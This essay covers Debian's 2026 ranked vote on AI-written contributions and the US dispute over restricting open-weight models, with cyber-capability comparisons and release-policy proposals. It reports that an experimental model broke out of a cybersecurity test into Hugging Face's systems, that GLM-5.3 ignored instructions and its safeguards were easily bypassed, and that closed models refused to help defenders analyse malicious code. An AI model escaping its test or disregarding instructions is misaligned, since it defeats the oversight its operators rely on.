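Five of the six options that remained after the second step let people contribute AI-written work, and the sixth, Created by humans, forbade it. Each of the six beat "None of the above" among voters who expressed a preference between the two. If Debian had asked its developers to agree or disagree with each option separately, as a Polis vote does, it might well have found majorities for both Responsible Use and a ban on AI output, two policies it could not adopt together.

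At least 69 of the 425 voters must have ranked both Responsible Use and Created by humans above "None of the above", since 281 ranked the first above it and 213 ranked the second above it. They may have thought that either rule was better than continued argument. Ranked ballots also record which of the two options these people preferred, which agree-or-disagree votes would not have done. In the direct contest between the two, Responsible Use won by 251 to 139.

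The ballots also show support for positions that lost. The climate option, which would have had Debian call the climate damage a deal-breaker, lost to Responsible Use by 90 votes. But voters preferred it to "None of the above", which meant passing no resolution, by 225 to 176. A vote for a single favourite could have hidden this support, because people who liked the climate option but slightly preferred another would have been counted only under the other option.

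In *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026), the Debian developer Wouter Verhelst praises Debian's voting system for allowing "a rich expression of opinion", but says that ranking the options on such a complicated ballot was not easy. He considers the current state of LLMs disastrous because of their energy use and their makers' disregard for licences, but sees no technical reason why it has to stay that way. He finds the climate option closest to his own view.

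A ranking still does not show how strongly a voter feels. Someone who slightly preferred Responsible Use to the climate option cancelled out someone with the opposite preference who would leave Debian over the question. The pairwise totals also do not show how many people ranked the winner first, since an option can win every contest because many people rank it second.

### Why ranking policies is not ranking values

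Raphaël Hertzog's ballot shows how much a person's values can differ from the policy they choose. In *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) writes that he would make AI disappear if he had a magic wand, because he thinks its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If he made the laws, he would forbid new data centres that did not supply their own renewable energy. But he also wanted a result that would not divide Debian, drive away newcomers or become hard to defend in the long term. He therefore ranked conditional permission and Accept at the top, then Cautious and Climate, then Responsible Use. He put the bans last, below "None of the above".

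Hertzog's ballot is probably a misleading guide to his values. He ranked two permissive policies above the climate option because he was judging what a rule would do to Debian, and he may care more about the climate than many people who ranked them the other way round. Other voters may have doubted that a ban could work, or thought that governments should deal with emissions.

The options also combined several values. A voter might have preferred conditional permission to Responsible Use for its call for disclosure, its requirement that contributors check copyright, or its list of concerns about AI that the winning text leaves out. The votes don't show which of these mattered to the 148 people who ranked it higher.

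The contest between the Cautious and climate options came closest to a vote on the reasons for avoiding AI. Both encouraged contributors, in almost the same words, to avoid AI where practical and to prefer human authorship, and both left the final decision to the contributor. They differed mainly in that Cautious listed several concerns, including copyright, privacy and the health of free software communities, while the climate option put the climate above them all. Cautious won by 225 to 155.

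Even this result doesn't show that 225 developers consider copyright or community more important than the climate. Some may have doubted how much LLMs harm the climate. Others may have thought an operating system project shouldn't make such a statement, or disliked being told that "the planet is burning". The Cautious option also protected maintainers who refuse AI-assisted work, which the climate option did not mention. Debian would have had to offer the same rule with different reasons, or ask voters to explain their choices, to learn how developers rank these values.

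### After the vote

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* explains that reviewers still cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a proposed change, and contributors do not have to say. The winning text makes contributors accountable, but reviewers get no warning to look for the mistakes that AI tends to make, so they still have to do much of the work that worried the supporters of option 7.

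The text has a few firmer rules. Contributors should not give outside AI services confidential information, such as details of undisclosed security flaws, without permission. They should also seek agreement before making automated changes to many packages, and a human must oversee the process.

Nussbaum, whose option had come second, regretted that the winning text "does not acknowledge all the legitimate concerns around AI", including its environmental impact and the strain that AI companies' scrapers put on websites. *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes this statement and his calculation that the community was split 64% to 36% between Responsible Use and the most popular ban. These percentages match the official count of 251 to 139.

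The same post quotes the resignation of Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded four of the more restrictive options. He wrote that "the most pro-LLM of all options" had won, and that neutrality towards technology with fascist backers amounted to collaboration. Nussbaum's *Debian General Resolution* (2026), a comparison of the options made with AI help before the vote, gives some support to Le Gonidec's ranking of the winning option, Responsible Use. It labels that option "Neutral" but puts the label at the permissive end of its scale, beyond "Accept".

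In *Debian and the sirens* (2026), Joey Hess, who left Debian twelve years ago, worries that AI will remove the incentive to simplify anything and that Debian may come to depend on proprietary software for its own development. He once wrote a tool that replaced most of the long, repetitive instructions needed to build a Debian package. If he had had an LLM thirty years ago, he writes, he might have let it generate those instructions instead. Depending on proprietary software would make Debian's development less open, even if every package remained free. None of the options addressed this risk directly, although contributors could reduce it by using models that they can run themselves.

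Prakash (2026), in *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, expects the decision to set a precedent and lead more projects to accept AI. Debian can change its position fairly easily, because the winning text describes the project's current position and says that it may evolve without another resolution. No further resolution on AI appears to have followed by early December 2026. Zhou's question about models without training data remains open, so the developers who review new packages still have no membership vote to guide them.

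## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

American officials were considering restrictions on open-weight models in the same week that Debian opened its formal discussion of AI-written contributions, on 23 July 2026. The question for the open movement became whether a government should stop people from publishing or using a capable model. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, responded on 24 July with a public letter opposing restrictions.

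### What Washington was considering

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 20 July that American AI executives were warning about Chinese models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, published later that month, says officials were reportedly discussing trade block-lists, security warnings and perhaps an executive order aimed at open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) links the industry's response to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The administration had also considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation, or training one model on the output of another.

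People on both sides spoke of a "ban", but they could have meant several different measures:

- A ban on use would stop American businesses from running Chinese open-weight models. The weights would stay online for everyone else, including criminals.
- A limit on publication would stop developers from releasing the weights of models past some threshold of danger. It would bind only developers within the law's reach.
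- A testing requirement would make developers check a model before release. Its effect would depend on what the law required when a model failed.

The reported measures mainly concerned Chinese models and their American users, so they came closest to a ban on use, but much of the argument that followed was about publication.

### The letter of 24 July

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the history of open-source software and then makes an economic case. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training their own. Competition lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

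The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model when they release it, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because attackers use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They ask the government to fund computing power and shared datasets, avoid "premature restrictions", and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

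The signatories claim that openness often produces safety, much as Mozilla's 2023 statement did, and nothing in their letter ranks openness above safety. Their objection to "premature" restrictions also leaves room for later ones. But they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", a difficult standard to apply to a release that nobody can undo. The letter leaves unclear whether "demonstrated" covers the results of tests before release or only harm to actual victims. Test results could let a regulator act in time, but if harm to victims is required, the first proof of danger would arrive after thousands of people had copies of the model.

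The list of signatories grew quickly. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft shepherded the letter, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the original 25 signatories, and that these sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Google also signed that weekend. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and a later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on Microsoft's website lists 273, not including Anthropic.

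Most of the letter's 273 signatories are companies. The later signatories from the open movement include WordPress.org and EleutherAI, whose researchers had helped test whether filtering training data could make open models safer. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), Creative Commons, Debian and the Free Software Foundation are not listed. Their absence is not evidence that they opposed the letter, and the OSI publicly agreed with much of it.

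### What the Open Source Initiative said about caution

The OSI's one clear concession in its July statement was that AI's current capabilities make it sensible to seek "a more mindful approach" to developing and releasing the technology. This was notable because the OSI had kept safety out of its definition of Open Source AI. But the OSI did not name any model that a developer should have withheld or give a threshold for withholding one, and it moved straight on to the drawbacks of restrictions.

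It argued that researchers around the world would keep improving open models without the Americans, and that American start-ups would have to buy from the companies that were asking for the restrictions. American security researchers would also lose access to models that everyone else could still examine. These are good objections to a ban on use, but they are weaker against a limit on publication, because an unreleased model is not available to foreign attackers either.

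The OSI also cited research that had found "no evidence" that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This is hard to reconcile with what others have found. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist hostile prompts. Even some advocates of open models accept that, other things being equal, an open model is easier to misuse than a closed one.

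In August the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote that a surge of openness had defined 2026, "amid calls for both caution and support". In September it called the companies' claims about access and competition "all true" but complained that open weights give users only some of the four freedoms. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason to want training data and code as well, so that people can verify a model's output. It also backed calls for the United States to develop more open models.

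The remedy in September was therefore more openness, as it had been for the Debian developers who feared hidden backdoors. More openness does little against deliberate misuse in either case. In its statements, the OSI recommends labelling, evaluation and investment in security, but it does not describe any case in which a model should be withheld out of caution.

### How far open models trail closed ones

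The urgency of the dispute depended partly on how capable open models had become. If they trail closed ones by several years, the world has time to prepare for whatever they can do. If they trail by weeks, it has almost none. The UK AI Security Institute measured the gap for cyberattacks in July, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the hardest would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. In the second, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, the researchers looked for the closed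 model that had performed about as well and compared their release dates.

Barry has since made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cyber abilities.

| Test | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
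| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of their time | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its estimate the gap had narrowed. Both organisations found a gap of months, but they used different tests, so Barry's figure does not show that the gap widened again.

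The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either closed Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so success there may not carry over to a well-protected company. But AISI did not tune the open models for the tasks and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It tested only cybersecurity, so the six-month gap in hacking is weak evidence about the gap in biology.

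When closed models are improving fast, an open model that trails them by only months can be much less capable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint test by the British and American institutes on 41 known flaws, in which the most serious outcome was running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder adds that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not interfere. Those results suggested that some of July's alarm was premature, but the next major Chinese release made that view harder to defend.

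### GLM-5.3 and its delayed release

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model capable enough that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, the company gave selected security partners access.

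Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws in code, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model that only vetted organisations may use. On turning those flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, who report these figures, Z.ai's reason for publishing was that cyber defence tools should reach open-source developers and small teams. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the July letter a few weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since a person can oppose a prohibition and still fear a particular release, but this means that support for the letter is little guide to a signatory's view of individual releases.

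After GLM-5.3's weights were released, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that the model could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards in simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, and acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

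Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside confirmation matters. CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported results from the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model but behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. These findings are good evidence that GLM-5.3 is unusually dangerous for an open model, but none of the tests measured how many real attacks it has made possible.

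Z.ai had earlier helped write a framework for managing the risks of open models, and its two-week delay was a real but brief concession to safety. A partner could use that time to find and fix some flaws in its own software. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, a comparably skilled model, to trusted defenders since April, and they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Two weeks is a small fraction of that head start, and Z.ai could not withdraw its model after releasing it.

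### The argument from irreversible release

The case for limiting releases like this one has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards.
2. Some models can substantially help people to carry out serious attacks.
3. Publishing such a model therefore gives attackers lasting help that its developer could have denied them.
4. So a developer should not publish it unless tests show that the risk is acceptable.

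Almost everyone in the dispute, including the letter's signatories, accepts the first step. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI describes the result as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The second step is now well supported for cyberattacks, at least in simulations. The signatories and their allies have their best replies to the third step.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers. He argues that the people who worry Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were never customers. Many developers of strong open models are also outside the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

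The point about foreign developers is right, but the one about customers is overstated. A criminal can open an account, but a company that monitors its service may notice the misuse and close the account. A determined group might avoid this by using an open model, which is one reason the capability of the best open model matters.

Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. The strength of this argument about marginal risk depends on who publishes first. After GLM-5.3, a second open model with the same skills adds little danger, while one that is clearly better than anything already available adds a great deal. The argument from irreversibility therefore applies mainly to the most capable open model of its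 time and gives little reason to restrict the thousands of less capable ones.

Another reply is that the model is only one of several barriers. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials. In the chemistry example, governments control two of the poison's ingredients, so the recipe alone is not enough. Cyberattacks need no ingredients, so the main barrier left is the defender's own security, which is weak at many hospitals and town councils.

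Anthropic published Amodei's position on 27 July. He rejected a ban on Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber risk, biological risk and alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. He also supported tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against large-scale distillation.

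Amodei expects the tests to show whether open models are more dangerous, and thinks that new training methods may make them safer. His statement leaves out what should happen when an open model fails. The developer of a closed model could add filters, limit who may use it and try again, but the only reliable course for an open model may be to keep the weights private. In that case the testing requirement would limit publication, the issue that most divides the two sides. Amodei also admits that tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

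### The argument from defenders' access and concentrated power

The case against restrictions can be put in the same form:

1. Attackers will use advanced AI whatever law-abiding developers do.
2. Defenders therefore need models of comparable ability.
3. If only a few companies supply such models, they can refuse a request, and one company's failure affects everyone who depends on it.
4. So governments should not restrict open models.

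An incident in the summer of 2026 supports the second and third steps. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with closed commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

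A closed developer could reply that it should give trusted defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Such programmes help, but they have limits. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A company under attack also cannot wait while the developer reviews its application. The developer decides who counts as a defender, which favours a large bank over a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

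Amodei disputes the idea that wider access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. By contrast, a programmer who fixes a software flaw can send the repair to millions of computers within days, although many owners will be slow to install it. The argument that wider access favours defenders is therefore fairly strong for cybersecurity and much weaker for biology, and a rule that treats both alike will probably be wrong about one of them.

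Even in cybersecurity, defenders need access to some capable model that they can run and adapt, but this does not mean that every developer must be free to publish every model immediately. If closed models arrive half a year before comparable open ones, defenders with early access can use that time, and AISI encourages them to. The argument does show that a permanent restriction would need a dependable way to give small defenders access.

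Preventing concentrated power is a separate reason for openness, and it would matter even if nobody misused a model. Stoica questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems. The letter's phrase "single points of failure" refers to the safety side of this concern. A popular open model can also become a single point of failure, because thousands of products may inherit the same flaw, though its users can repair their own copies without waiting for the supplier.

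Krikorian's own analysis casts some doubt on how far open weights would prevent this concentration. He argues that power is moving to the "harness", the software around a model that decides what an AI agent can see, remember and do. He compares its customers to farmers who own their tractors but not the software inside. If he is right, open weights would be necessary but not sufficient, because a country could have excellent open models and still depend on a few companies for the systems that people use.

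### What each side stands to gain

Both arguments come largely from people whose employers have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Many of the smaller signatories build products on models they can download for free. Krikorian writes that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the money, and calls that gap "the prize". He sits on the board of Mozilla.ai, which could gain some of that money.

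Anthropic sells access to closed models. According to Axios, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business. Amodei accepts that a ban would protect American companies from competition but says this has never been his aim. His opposition to the ban supports that claim, but the measures he does support would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a developer that keeps control of its model can comply with testing rules more easily than one that releases the weights.

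OpenAI and Google are harder to classify. They sell closed models, so their signatures seem to go against their interests, but both have also released open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for instance, was well behind its best closed model, so a policy that allows such releases does the company little harm.

These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims against tests by organizations that sell neither open nor closed models, such as AISI and CAISI, but they don't show that either argument is wrong. A chip-maker's claim that defenders need open models could be true, as could a closed-model seller's claim that nobody can recall open models once they are released.

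### Tiered release and openness by default

The July letter left open what to do when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, but two earlier proposals address this question.

*Beyond the Binary*, CFG's report, proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety. A developer could share a capable model under suitable conditions, but would publish the weights only with credible evidence that it can control the risks. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that nobody had yet seen catastrophic misuse of an open model, but warns against treating this as proof of safety. It also recommends that policymakers distinguish advanced models from the rest. Even among the ten most downloaded text models in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

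Under this limit on openness, developers can still publish small and harmless models freely. Those who want to publish advanced models must first show that doing so is safe, which reverses the open movement's usual assumption.

By contrast, Ben Brooks argues in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He wants them to weigh proven risks against benefits, and to consider both how bad the harm would be and how confident anyone can be in the estimate. Otherwise, he fears, companies will keep their best models closed out of caution and everybody else will have to rent essential tools from them, a situation he calls "digital feudalism".

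Brooks weighs openness against other concerns, starting with a presumption in favour of openness. He rejects "an absolutist commitment to open-sourcing everything" and accepts restrictions on technology with no plausible lawful use. If necessary, he would also require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision.

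Brooks's rule and CFG's rule lead to different decisions when the evidence is poor. Suppose outside testers examine the volunteers' chemistry model and estimate a one-in-ten chance that it would let a beginner make a new and more dangerous poison, but say the true figure could be anywhere from one in a hundred to one in two. Under Brooks's rule, the estimate is probably too uncertain to justify keeping the model from 2,000 schools and laboratories. The volunteers would wait under CFG's rule because of that uncertainty, though they might give vetted laboratories access while the testers do more work.

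The events of 2026 exposed a weakness in each rule. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". A year later, this was no longer a safe assumption for cyberattacks. A government that had waited for confident evidence would have received much of it after GLM-5.3's weights were public. His optional requirement for an outside evaluation would have helped only if somebody had the power to delay the release in response.

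CFG's rule requires evidence that may not exist. To prove that an open model is safe, a developer has to show that its safeguards will withstand attempts to remove them, and the research on data filtering suggests that few safeguards do. A tiered system might never allow developers to publish the weights of the most capable models. CFG also found no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

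A release can't be undone, while a mistaken delay sets the laboratories back some months. That is a good reason to prefer CFG's burden of proof for the few models that would go well beyond what people can already download. For other models, Brooks's presumption makes more sense, because withholding them would protect almost nobody.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) expects a ban on open-weight models to leave the world with Chinese models and fewer safeguards. To reduce the conflict between openness and safety, he proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers who produce open models that meet set performance and safety standards, with payment only on delivery. He thinks the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had advanced open models to regulate. The plan depends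 on safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Nobody has yet developed these, so the money would first have to fund that work.

### Whether anyone asked the members

The letter lists organisations as signatories but does not explain how they decided to sign. Krikorian writes that Mozilla signed because "we believe in the spirit and substance of the letter", despite its differences with many of the other signatories. He mentions no vote or consultation of Mozilla's volunteers, and the OSI mentions none in its own statements. There is no public sign that any signatory from the open movement asked its members.

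The letter appeared four days after the report in *The Wall Street Journal*, which left little time for consultation. Debian needed more than a month to discuss and vote on a matter that concerned only its own contributors, and an organisation that wants to influence a government within a week cannot follow that procedure. Leaders often have authority to speak for their organisations, and most companies would not expect to consult anyone but their managers.

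The 273 signatures are therefore weak evidence of what people in the open movement think. They show that the leaders of Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI opposed a prohibition in July 2026. They do not show whether a Mozilla volunteer wanted a limit on models such as GLM-5.3, or whether a WordPress developer wanted no restrictions at all. Another letter from that week is better evidence of individuals' views. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These employees signed for themselves, but they were also self-selected and were not answering a question about open weights.

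### Government action up to December 2026

The American government's first steps went in the opposite direction from the July reports. In June, President Trump had signed an order that allowed officials to examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed the main AI companies a framework for the tests. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework left out American open-weight models and covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, which their developers would submit voluntarily. Officials might include open models later if their abilities increased sharply.

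Later that month the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was absent, so the government had not adopted the letter's view of open models as a foundation of American leadership either. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the testing framework was still unpublished and the models it covered still unclear. As of early December, the United States appears not to have imposed a general ban on open-weight models.

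As reported in August, the framework applies the most scrutiny to models that their developers can still correct or withdraw, and none to American open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released. This makes sense while open models are well behind closed ones. The framework would not have covered GLM-5.3, which is Chinese. An American open model of the same ability would come under review only if officials noticed the jump in ability before its developer published the weights.
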